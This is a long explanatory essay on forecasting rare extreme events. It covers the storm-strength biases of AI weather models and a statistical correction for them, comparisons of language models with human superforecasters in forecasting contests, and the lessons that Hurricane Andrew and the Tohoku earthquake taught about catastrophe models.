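Isaias, the Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026, had peak winds of about 104 knots and made landfall near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab, which found that DeepMind's model forecast the track most accurately. Three days ahead, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service came next. The physics-based ensembles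 from the same two organisations put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average.

The physics-based models also tended to forecast a weaker storm than the AI models did, so the AI models were right about the direction of the difference. But HurriLab's score measures only the track and how closely the ensemble members agree on it, so an ensemble could have scored very well and still been wrong about the wind speed by 30 knots.

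### Correcting ECMWF's model

ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, is the clearest example of a model that forecasts a storm's track well but not its strength. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS had errors 5 to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based model for most variables and predicted cyclone tracks substantially better. But AIFS had "no skill whatsoever" in forecasting strength during the 2025 hurricane season, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

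*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) tested AIFS's forecasts of storm strength on 70 storms from 2025. The average error was 28.9 knots and the average bias was −28.8 knots. Because these are almost the same size, nearly every forecast was too weak. AIFS never predicted anything stronger than a tropical storm, even for Typhoon Ragasa, which reached Category 5.

The researchers left AIFS unchanged and trained a second system to predict its errors:

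corrected wind = AIFS wind + 0.6 × T + 0.4 × N

T is the average correction from five sets of decision trees, which use 112 inputs such as the storm's forecast position and strength. N is the average correction from five neural networks, which use some of the same inputs along with the forecast winds, temperature and humidity around the storm. For example, when AIFS predicts 50 knots, with T at 52 and N at 47, the corrected forecast is 100 knots. Training used storms from 2016 to 2024 and gave double weight to cases of rapid intensification. A coding agent, Claude Fable 5, built the system in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

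The table shows results for unseen 2025 storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, where official forecasts exist. A negative bias means the forecasts were too weak.

| Forecast | Error, all cases (knots) | Bias, all cases | Error, rapid intensification | Bias, rapid intensification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 35.3 | −35.3 | 71.1 | −71.1 |
| AIFS with correction | 11.0 | −3.2 | 20.9 | −19.5 |
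| DeepMind | 10.7 | −4.5 | 23.8 | −23.0 |
| Official forecast | 10.7 | +0.6 | 20.1 | −19.7 |

Across all oceans, the correction cut the bias from −28.8 to −1.9 knots. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly higher corrected error for rapid intensification, about 23 knots. With either figure, the differences between the corrected model, DeepMind's model and the official forecast are not statistically significant.

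The success of a correction that takes so little computing suggests that AIFS's forecasts already contained much of the information needed to predict strength. Gomez and colleagues had found something similar with two other AI models, from whose forecasts even a linear formula extracted information about future strength that the starting conditions didn't contain. Their corrected forecasts also gave reliable probabilities up to five days ahead. But part of AIFS's improvement comes from the correction's use of current strength estimates from the Center and other agencies, whereas AIFS starts from a weather map on which the storm is already too weak.

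All four forecasts still underestimated storm strength during rapid intensification, the last three by about 20 knots. Some of this shortfall is probably due to the selection effect, since the test picks out storms that strengthened sharply. The official forecasts were almost unbiased overall but still fell 19.7 knots short in these cases.

Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. In the Southern Hemisphere, the corrected forecasts were still 9.7 knots too weak on average. The decision-tree part of the correction also can't keep growing for storms stronger than those of 2016 to 2024, because a decision tree gives the same output for every case beyond the most extreme threshold it has learned. The neural networks have no such strict limit, but the FourCastNet experiment gives reason to doubt that they would extend the pattern correctly to stronger storms.

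The correction has so far passed a test on past storms, but that is weaker evidence than a season of live use. Maier-Gerber and colleagues plan to run it in real time and apply it to ECMWF's AI ensemble, and they expect satellite images and ocean heat data to help with the hardest cases. In September 2026 Lowry still advised caution about weak hurricane forecasts from that ensemble.

### Winter storms

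Winter storms at middle latitudes are much larger than hurricanes and far more common, so they give a bigger sample. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, tracked 1,008 of these storms between October 2023 and March 2024 and compared seven deterministic AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model. The AI models predicted the storms' positions about as well as the physics-based model up to ten days ahead, and two were better at four to eight days.

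All seven AI models forecast storms that were too weak. Ten days ahead, the central pressures from Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, AIFS and FourCastNet's second version were too high by just under 5 hectopascals on average, while those from FengWu, Aurora and FuXi were too high by about 10. The physics-based model had almost no bias for the first eight days, but its pressure errors were similar in average size to those of the first four AI models. Those four had smaller random errors, which offset their bias, as expected if those models smooth their forecasts.

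Dacre and colleagues found the same pressure bias when they checked the AI models against the coarser ERA5, so the grid is probably not its main cause. The grid explains more of the error in peak winds. The AI models' wind errors were already 2 to 3 metres per second six hours ahead when measured against ECMWF's detailed analysis. The errors were smaller against ERA5, but even the best models' winds were 1 to 1.5 metres per second too weak. Damage grows roughly with the cube of wind speed, so a shortfall of that size would understate the damage from a 25 metre-per-second wind by 12 to 17%.

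The shortfall looked larger when the researchers counted only periods of strong gales. Selecting those periods could explain some of the increase, but not the bias over all storms. Dacre and colleagues conclude that these models should not be used to issue wind warnings. That advice fits the seven models tested, which each give a single forecast, but it may not apply to ensembles or to models trained on wind records. The study also covered only one winter, too short a period for a separate analysis of the most extreme storms.

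### How much a record in use can show

Data from a thousand winter storms and two hurricane seasons are enough to establish a large, steady bias such as AIFS's 29 knots, and to show that AI models can rival the best track forecasts. The evidence on Category 5 storms is much weaker. In the results by storm category that Allen, Bruinsma and their colleagues report, all the Category 5 data come from two storms.

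The number of forecasts makes the record look larger than it is, because many of them are for the same storm. The Center's five-day comparison for the Atlantic in 2025 has 59 forecasts from at most 11 named storms. If they came from 8 storms, and errors for the same storm had a correlation of 0.5, the 59 forecasts would provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. Chance also matters when events are rare. Even if a forecast of three Category 5 hurricanes in a season were perfectly calibrated, the season could have none or seven.

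Calibration is easier to check for common events. The Center gives each area of disturbed weather a probability of becoming a tropical cyclone, and it issued 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low between 70 and 90%. The seven-day probabilities were too low between 10 and 30%. Rapid intensification is rarer, with 23 episodes in the Atlantic that year. Testers would need about 320 independent forecasts of 10% to show that the true rate was 15%, and the Center issued only 240 Atlantic storm forecasts that year, whatever the probability.

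More storm seasons test a model better only if the model stays the same. DeepMind ran WeatherNext Cyclones in the 2025 season, put the later WeatherNext 2 into operation that October, and by September 2026 was showing experimental forecasts from WeatherNext 3. ECMWF's correction has a similar problem, because it was trained on the errors of one version of AIFS and a new version will have different errors. Developers can rerun a new model on old storms, but they already know which of those storms became disasters.

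The people who evaluate the forecasts partly overlap with the people who build the models. Cangialosi and Martinez, who worked on the Center's 2025 report, are co-authors of DeepMind's *Nature* paper, as are James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, and Wallace Hogsett, who founded HurriLab. Fixed formulas and public storm data leave little room for bias in an average error, but there is more room for it in choosing which storms to highlight and which scores to publish.

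## Language models and human forecasters on unlikely world events

A hurricane season brings several similar storms, so even a short record of forecasts gives some evidence of how accurate they are. Coups, pandemics and mathematical breakthroughs have much less in common, and many of them will happen once or not at all while a given language model is in use. Researchers compare language models with people by giving both the same questions about the near future and waiting to see what happens, but most of those questions are not about rare events.

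### Where the contests stand in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest, the Metaculus Cup, for people and AI systems. In spring 2026 people took the top two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September AI systems took the top two places, the first win for an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins, but the change is consistent with other evidence. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted AI systems in five of the top ten places in late August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people.

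Metaculus also compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. It picks the bots by their results on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the outcome that occurred. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 points per question for the summer. On a question where the professionals gave the right answer 50%, that is like the bots giving it 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20, which is like giving it 41%.

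The gap between the teams in the summer was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). This implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be about 6 points in either direction. Metaculus warned that its similar spring result "should not be confused with a tie", because there were too few questions to show that the teams were equal. In the individual summer rankings, people still held the top four places and six of the top ten.

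ForecastBench is a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the other half from data series such as share prices. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

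The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the institute has to adjust the scores for differences in question difficulty. It planned a new round with them for fall 2026. In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It says that language models haven't equalled its forecasters in its client work, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

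On market questions, forecasters also see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score about 70.9 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the earlier price and 68.1 with it. A model's 2% forecast on a market question may therefore mostly reflect the price it was shown.

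### How many unlikely events the contests contain

Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* covers 99 questions that both the bot and human teams answered, 63 of them yes-or-no questions. It doesn't report how many forecasts were below 5% or 1%, and it has no calibration curve. But about a third of all the yes-or-no questions in the bots' contest resolved Yes, so most can't have been about very unlikely events. Even if all 63 shared questions had been about events with a 1% chance, there would have been a 53% chance that none happened.

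If a tenth of the shared questions were about events given a 1% chance, it would take more than 30 years, at three seasons a year, to collect the roughly 1,000 such questions needed to show that the true rate was 2%. The contest scores wouldn't reveal the error sooner, because errors on small probabilities have little effect on them. In a 100-question contest, giving ten 0.1% events a 1% chance would typically lower the bots' score by 0.09 points per question, far less than the uncertainty of 6 points.

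ForecastBench has more data. Dominus found that half of its market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which is roughly 1,500 of about 3,000 resolved questions. If those prices were typically two points from 0 or 100%, about 30 of the questions should have had the unlikely outcome. If the questions were independent, that would be enough to show whether a typical system's 2% forecasts should have been 4%, but far too few to check a forecast of 0.1%.

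There is much less data on human forecasters. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and at most about 28 of those would be nearly settled. If each of the 28 were two percentage points from certainty, the expected number of surprises would be about 0.5. That is too few to tell whether people or machines forecast unlikely events better.

Dominus reports that the average entry did worst against the market on questions where the price was closest to 0 or 100%. Its Brier score relative to the market was 0.035 worse on those questions than on the most uncertain ones. Giving a 2% event a 20% chance adds 0.032 to the expected Brier score, so many systems may be hedging. The gap could also arise because the comparison uses a market price ten days newer than the one the systems saw, and news during those days may have settled some questions. Among the 90 entries that matched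 or beat the market, the gap was only 0.013.

Simulated worlds could get around the shortage of events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the institute's work with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay repeatedly from the same saved position. The institute is using it to test forecasts of what would happen if one thing changed. About a year earlier, it had found language models significantly worse on questions of this kind. The same method could test small probabilities, since 10,000 replays would show whether a forecast of 0.1% was right. It wouldn't show whether a model that is calibrated on the game is also calibrated on real wars.

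### What errors on small probabilities would look like

A model could misjudge unlikely events in several ways, and some would be hard to see in an ordinary calibration curve, which plots how often events happen against their stated probabilities.

Hedging pulls forecasts towards 50%. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a convenient way to describe this. They are zero at 50% and become more negative as the probability falls. A model that halves the log-odds turns a true 1% into about 9%. Averaging several runs of a model can have a similar effect. If four runs give an event 0.1% and one gives it 5%, the average is about 1%.

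Overconfidence makes small probabilities too small. A model that doubles the log-odds would report a true 10% chance as about 1.2%. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes overconfidence as persistent and widespread in language models' forecasts. In its tests, the probabilities from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, differed from the observed frequencies by about 20 percentage points on average. That average covers forecasts at every probability level, so it doesn't show how wrong the small probabilities were.

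Rounding removes the differences between very small probabilities. Metaculus's prompt for its own bots ends with a template for a two-digit percentage between 0 and 100. A model that follows the template literally has to forecast either 0% or 1% for an event with a 0.1% probability.

Forecasts that only repeat learned base rates are the hardest problem to detect. Suppose that coups happen in 2% of countries a year, and that ten fragile countries each face an 11% chance while ninety stable ones face 1%. A model that gives every country 2% is calibrated, but its forecasts for the fragile countries are less than a fifth of the true probability. Metaculus's prompt encourages forecasts close to the base rate with the instruction that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That advice is good for most questions but less useful for finding the exceptions.

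| Error | True chance | Stated chance | What the forecasts would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 1% | 9% | Unlikely events happen less often than stated |
| Overconfidence | 10% | 1.2% | Unlikely events happen more often than stated |
| Rounding | 0.1% | 0% or 1% | Forecasts bunch at whole numbers, and a 0% event can happen |
| Base rate only | 11% or 1% | 2% | Nothing wrong until someone separates high-risk cases from the rest |

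These errors can also cancel out, so a system that hedges on elections and is overconfident about wars may have an overall calibration curve that looks fine. A useful test would report the curve for forecasts below 5% separately for each subject, with the number of events used for each point. Neither the institute's July report nor Dominus's analysis includes such a test.

### Calibration of the market prices

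Many systems have access to market prices, so the markets' own record on unlikely events matters. *The knowability of the future* examines about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and finds that events happened about as often as the prices implied, which is strong evidence of calibration overall. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the same research found consistent over- or underestimates in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that combining subjects can hide large differences in calibration on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket.

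Economists have long known of a bias in betting markets that makes outsiders look more likely to win than they are. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) looked for it in 178 resolved Polymarket contracts. Events with low-priced contracts happened less often than the prices implied, but the sample was too small to establish the bias. Dividing the contracts into ten groups leaves about 18 in each, and if 18 contracts are priced at 5%, only about one of the events should happen. If the bias is real, a language model that copies the price of an unlikely event will overstate its probability.

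Even a large sample can mislead if evaluators check it too early. A question resolves Yes as soon as the event happens but can't resolve No until the deadline. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about whether something will happen within five years, each with a true probability of 10%. If the events are spread evenly over time, after two years about 40 questions will have resolved Yes and none will have resolved No. A calibration curve drawn from the resolved questions at that point would show the 10% forecasts coming true every time.

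*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates surprisingly-early bias in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 1.7% of the events had a deadline after the researchers collected the data, but removing them visibly changed the calibration curve. The bias makes forecasters appear to underestimate unlikely events, and is probably strongest for questions with distant deadlines.

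### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious test of human judgement about extreme events began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians:

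| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. They exchanged arguments for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

Waiting will not settle the disagreement soon. If the risk of a catastrophe were the same every year, the chance of reaching 2030 without one would be 99.0% by the superforecasters' figure and 97.7% by the experts'. Eight years without a catastrophe would therefore be only about 1.3% more likely if the superforecasters were right, which is almost no evidence in their favor.

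Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made the estimated risk of extinction about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought that this affected tournament participants less, since the experts had mostly considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, but no comparable experiment on the participants has measured the difference. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to think about the event.

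The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

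These results may be weaker evidence of failure on unlikely events than they appear. One mistaken belief about how fast AI would improve could explain all four misses, so they are closer to one failure than to four. The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would succeed, so it could only have an answer this early if progress was fast. On other questions, both groups expected too much progress. They predicted much cheaper green hydrogen, and far more carbon dioxide removed from the air by machines, than turned out to be the case.

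AI systems have made the same kind of error in forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. In September OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). One event at 5% is weak evidence of miscalibration. But Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests that a language model as accurate as a superforecaster may share the superforecaster's blind spots.

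Across the resolved questions, individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat a rule that extended past trends.

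The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every risk. The forecasters who had been right so far included both pessimists and optimists about 2100, so the institute could not use short-term accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose long-term estimates to trust.

### Probability and payoff

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real-World Payoffs* (2020) that even a perfectly calibrated probability can leave out the most important fact about a disaster, its severity. A yes-or-no question resolves the same way whether a loss is slightly or enormously above the threshold, but the damage differs. When losses have a heavy tail, correctly predicting whether a loss will cross the threshold gives little information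 about the expected damage.

Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of losing more than $1 billion to cyberattacks. If the amount above $1 billion follows an exponential distribution with a scale of $1 billion, the average loss in such a year is $2 billion. If it follows a generalized Pareto distribution with the same scale and a shape of 0.8, the average is $6 billion. A forecaster who says 2% is calibrated and gets the same score in both cases, but the expected loss from such years is $40 million a year in the first case and $120 million in the second. If an insurer assumed the first case and charged $60 million a year to cover these losses, but the second case was true, it would make a profit in 98 years out of 100 and still lose an average of $60 million a year.

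The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced superforecasters, replied with Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They argue that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions with quick answers, and never aimed to estimate the tails of distributions. They see the two approaches as complementary, since tournaments reward correct warnings with few false alarms, while Taleb wants protection against ruin even if that means many false alarms. They also object that anyone who recommends a costly precaution must be implicitly judging probabilities.

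Taleb's arithmetic is correct, and the design of forecasting contests supports his point. Metaculus asks for whole distributions on some questions, but one question about aircraft deliveries grouped all numbers above 150 into a single answer, so a forecaster got no extra credit for knowing whether the total would be 151 or 1,000. Metaculus also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within a question's range, so the bots' worst numerical forecasts don't count against them.

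But the probability still matters. If the chance of losing more than $1 billion is 0.2% instead of 2%, the expected loss in the heavy-tailed case falls from $120 million to $12 million a year. In this example, a tenfold error in the probability changes the expected loss more than choosing the wrong tail, which changes it by a factor of three. The objection about implicit probabilities is also sound. A government can't prepare for every disaster, so it needs some idea of which ones are more likely, even if it rightly gives extra weight to those it could not recover from.

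A tournament could narrow the gap by asking about several thresholds, such as $1 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion. The expected loss equals the chance of exceeding each level, added up over all levels, so enough yes-or-no questions would determine it. The institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in fall 2026. Forecasters answer these by giving the level that an outcome has a given chance of staying below. The questions would test whether language models can forecast an event's size in addition to its probability.

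Forecasting contests cannot score forecasts at the highest thresholds. In the heavy-tailed example, losses above $50 billion make up about 40% of the expected loss from bad years but occur about once in 5,000 years. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge that it is unclear how much their methods improve judgements of rare, high-impact events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, go further and call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A language model that matches the best people in these tournaments is likewise untested on the rarest, highest-impact events.

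## What Hurricane Andrew and the Tohoku earthquake showed about catastrophe models

Insurers had to estimate rare losses long before anyone trained neural networks on weather data. A company that insures houses against hurricanes needs to know how much it could lose in a bad year, but most companies' records contain no year that bad. Insurers mostly relied on those records until 1992, when Hurricane Andrew discredited the method and simulation replaced it. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake was larger than anything the simulations allowed for.

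### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model simulates disasters and adds up what they would cost. Tabucchi and Grossi (2012), in *2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Catastrophe Modeling Response*, describe the parts of the models at their company, Risk Management Solutions (RMS). Modellers start with an event set, a long list of possible storms or earthquakes, each with a yearly rate. For each event, the model calculates the intensity at every insured building, such as the wind speed or the strength of shaking. Damage curves, which differ by building type, convert that intensity into the share of the building's value lost. A financial module then applies the terms of the insurance policies. Sorting the losses by size gives the exceedance probability curve, which shows how likely the insurer is to lose more than any given amount.

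Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses on one stretch of coast, each worth $200,000. For each house, the owner pays for damage up to 2% of its value, and the insurer pays the rest. To keep the example small, the event set has only four storms, and each storm does the same damage to every house.

| Simulated storm | Rate per year | Damage to each house | Insurer's loss | Rate of losses at least this large |
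|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 3% | $20 million | 0.13 |
| Moderate | 0.02 | 7% | $100 million | 0.03 |
| Strong | 0.008 | 22% | $400 million | 0.01 |
| Extreme | 0.002 | 52% | $1 billion | 0.002 |

In the last column, the 100-year loss is $400 million. Multiplying each loss by its rate and adding the results gives an average of $9.2 million a year, and the two rarest storms account for more than half of it. Over 17 years, there is an 84% chance that neither strikes. An insurer that set its premiums from its own claims over such a period would typically estimate its losses at $4 million a year and charge less than half of what it needed.

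A simulation avoids this mistake only if its event set is right. If the modellers left out the extreme storm, the model's estimate of the average loss would drop by about a fifth, and its estimates of the losses expected every ten or thirty years would barely change. But its estimate of the 500-year loss would fall from $1 billion to $400 million, and the error would probably not show up in decades of claims.

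### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on 24 August 1992 with winds of 165 miles per hour. It was the first major hurricane to make landfall in Florida in 17 years, according to Verisk's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that many insurers had relied mainly on past losses, actuarial projections and their underwriters' judgement. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, typically knew the total value of the property they covered in a state but little about where in the state it was, according to Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022).

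Hurricane Hugo, which struck near Charleston in 1989, had cost insurers about $4 billion. Insurance & Technology reports that insurers had come to believe a hurricane could cost them at most $7 billion. In Clark's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, the founder of a small modelling company recalls an underwriter at Lloyd's of London dismissing the damage as "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base".

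Karen Clark had started that company, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), in 1987. Within hours of landfall she ran Andrew through her hurricane model and faxed its loss estimate of $13 billion to about 30 clients, most of them reinsurers in London. One client had bet her five pounds that the storm would cost the industry no more than $6 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022).

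The final figure was $15.5 billion, including $15 billion in Florida. The total was 2.6 times the client's limit and 2.2 times the supposed maximum. Clark's estimate was about 16% too low. Verisk counts 11 insurers that became insolvent, while Insurance Journal's *25 Years Later* (2017) counts 16 or more. The two counts may cover different periods.

Recent claims failed as a guide to the worst case. Clark argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, written in November 1992, that the damage should have surprised no one in the industry and that Andrew was far from the worst possible storm. Wider records support her. A tally by the US weather agency NOAA in Kunreuther's *Paying the Price* (1998) lists 159 hurricanes that hit the coast between Texas and Maine, 17 of them Category 4 or 5. Such storms were rare in any one state but not along the coast as a whole, which is why statisticians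 pool records from several places.

Old claims also understate what the same storm would cost today. In 2017 Clark estimated that a repeat of Andrew would cost insurers about $50 billion, and she attributed nearly all of the increase to higher property values (Claims Journal, *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*, 2017). The increase works out to almost 5% a year. At that rate, a 20-year-old claim is only about 40% of what the same damage would cost now.

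The $13 billion estimate, often treated as proof that simulation works, tested only part of the model. Clark already knew that the storm had happened, where it had landed and how strong it was, so her estimate checked the wind, damage and insurance calculations. It provided no evidence on whether the event set gave the right rate for storms like Andrew, which insurers need to know before the season starts.

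### What the new models missed

After Andrew, reinsurers adopted catastrophe models widely, and primary insurers followed. By 1997 new reinsurers in Bermuda were using them to price disaster cover, according to Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997). Clark said in 2017 that the basic method hadn't changed since Andrew, but that modellers had used claims from later storms to adjust the damage curves and insurers now supplied the exact location of each building.

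A hurricane's losses depend heavily on where it makes landfall. Verisk estimated that a storm like Andrew would cost more than $138 billion if it came ashore 8 miles further north, closer to Miami. That is well over twice Clark's estimate for a repeat on the original track, although the two figures come from different models. A reinsurer that knew only Florida's total property value could not have estimated that difference.

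The models left out some kinds of loss. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, modellers at RMS began using the term "Super Cat" for disasters where much of the loss comes from the consequences of the first event. Tabucchi and Grossi list failed flood defences, forced evacuations and wider economic damage as the main examples in Japan in 2011. A model can include the right storm in its event set and still underestimate the loss if it leaves out what happens when a sea wall breaks.

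### The earthquake that Japan's maps excluded

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of about magnitude 9 struck off north-east Japan. The tsunami overtopped sea walls 10 metres high, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing. In the city of Kamaishi, a $1.6 billion breakwater collapsed. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, report that 935 people died there and that many of them could have left in time but believed they were safe.

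Before the 2011 earthquake, the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion put the chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi prefecture within 30 years at 99%. Its hazard maps divided the Japan Trench into eight zones. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar, 2011) gives the largest magnitudes it expected as 8 to 8.3 in the northern zones and below 7.5 in the two southern ones. The maps allowed for only two neighbouring zones, both off Miyagi, to break together. The 2011 earthquake broke five segments of the trench.

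These differences are larger than they look, because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. It depends on the seismic moment M, which is the stiffness of the rock times the area that slips times the distance it slips:

m = (2/3) × (log₁₀ M − 9)

The seismic moment M is in newton-metres. Each extra unit of magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32, so a magnitude 9 earthquake has about 11 times the moment of an 8.3 and about 180 times that of a 7.5.

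Stein and colleagues say the official hazard map gave less than a 0.1% chance of shaking strong enough to damage well-built structures over 30 years. That implies a return period of more than 30,000 years, but the shaking came within two years. They trace the error to several assumptions that supported one another.

The first assumption was that the known record contained the largest possible earthquake. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar describe Japan's list of significant earthquakes as complete back to 1600, which is a long record for the field. But if magnitude 9 earthquakes strike the Japan Trench every 1,000 years on average, there is a 67% chance of seeing none in 400 years.

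A theory about plates seemed to explain why no magnitude 9 earthquakes had been recorded off Tohoku. In 1980, the seismologists Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the largest known earthquakes at different trenches and found magnitude 9 earthquakes only where young plates moved quickly. The plate off Tohoku is old. The pattern made physical sense, since a young plate is more buoyant and should press harder against the plate above it. But it rested on a few decades of reliable measurements, and magnitude 9 earthquakes occur less than once a decade worldwide. If the pattern had held, the 2004 Sumatra earthquake would have reached about magnitude 8 at most, but it reached 9.3. The pattern disappeared when researchers added newer data.

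Seismologists also disagreed about how much of the plates' movement causes earthquakes. Past earthquakes on the Japan Trench accounted for less than a quarter of the movement, so some researchers concluded that the plates mostly slid past each other without causing earthquakes. That reasoning was close to circular. Their estimate of this sliding was high partly because the largest earthquake was missing from the record, and they then used the estimate as a reason not to expect one that large. Satellite measurements published from 2000 onwards showed that much more of the boundary was locked and building up strain.

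Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar, who worked at AIR, explain that a rupture of several zones had no historical precedent, so any return period for it would have been speculative. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but leaving the earthquake out was also speculative, because it gave the event a probability of zero. A return period of 1,000 years, though uncertain, would have meant a 3% chance in 30 years.

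### What older and wider evidence allowed

The Jogan tsunami flooded the Tohoku coast in 869. Researchers studying its deposits reported in 2001 that the coast might have had three tsunamis that large in 3,000 years. Some villages had stone tablets warning people not to build below a certain point. Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Aftershocks and the lessons learned* (2013) quotes a product manager at the modelling company EQECAT, who says scientists knew something about the 869 event but hadn't included it in the national maps.

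The Jogan evidence pointed more clearly to a tsunami than to a magnitude 9 earthquake. The 2001 researchers estimated the Jogan earthquake at magnitude 8.3, and Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar give 8.6. Using this evidence would have strengthened the case for higher sea walls, but would not by itself have corrected the assumed maximum magnitude.

Smaller earthquakes also gave evidence of how often the largest ones occur. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, a pattern called the Gutenberg-Richter law. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar count 78 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more on the Japan Trench between 1600 and the 2011 earthquake, including 21 of at least 7.5 and 4 of at least 8. Applying the law to all 78 gives one magnitude 9 earthquake about every 500 years, and applying it to the 4 largest gives one about every 1,000 years.

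This extrapolation can't continue indefinitely. Each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes 10 times rarer but gives them 32 times the moment, so the total moment would be infinite without some upper limit. In extreme value theory, seismic moment has a Pareto tail with a shape parameter of about 1.5, and the mean is infinite for any shape of 1 or more. It is hard to find the magnitude above which earthquakes become rarer than this tail predicts.

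Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, describe two ways to estimate the magnitude at which large earthquakes start to become much rarer. The first fits a curve to the earthquake record. For the zone from Japan to Kamchatka, using data from 1977 to 2010, they got a best estimate of 8.7. They could rule out values below about 8.2 but could not set an upper bound. The 1952 Kamchatka earthquake, in the same zone, had reached magnitude 9.

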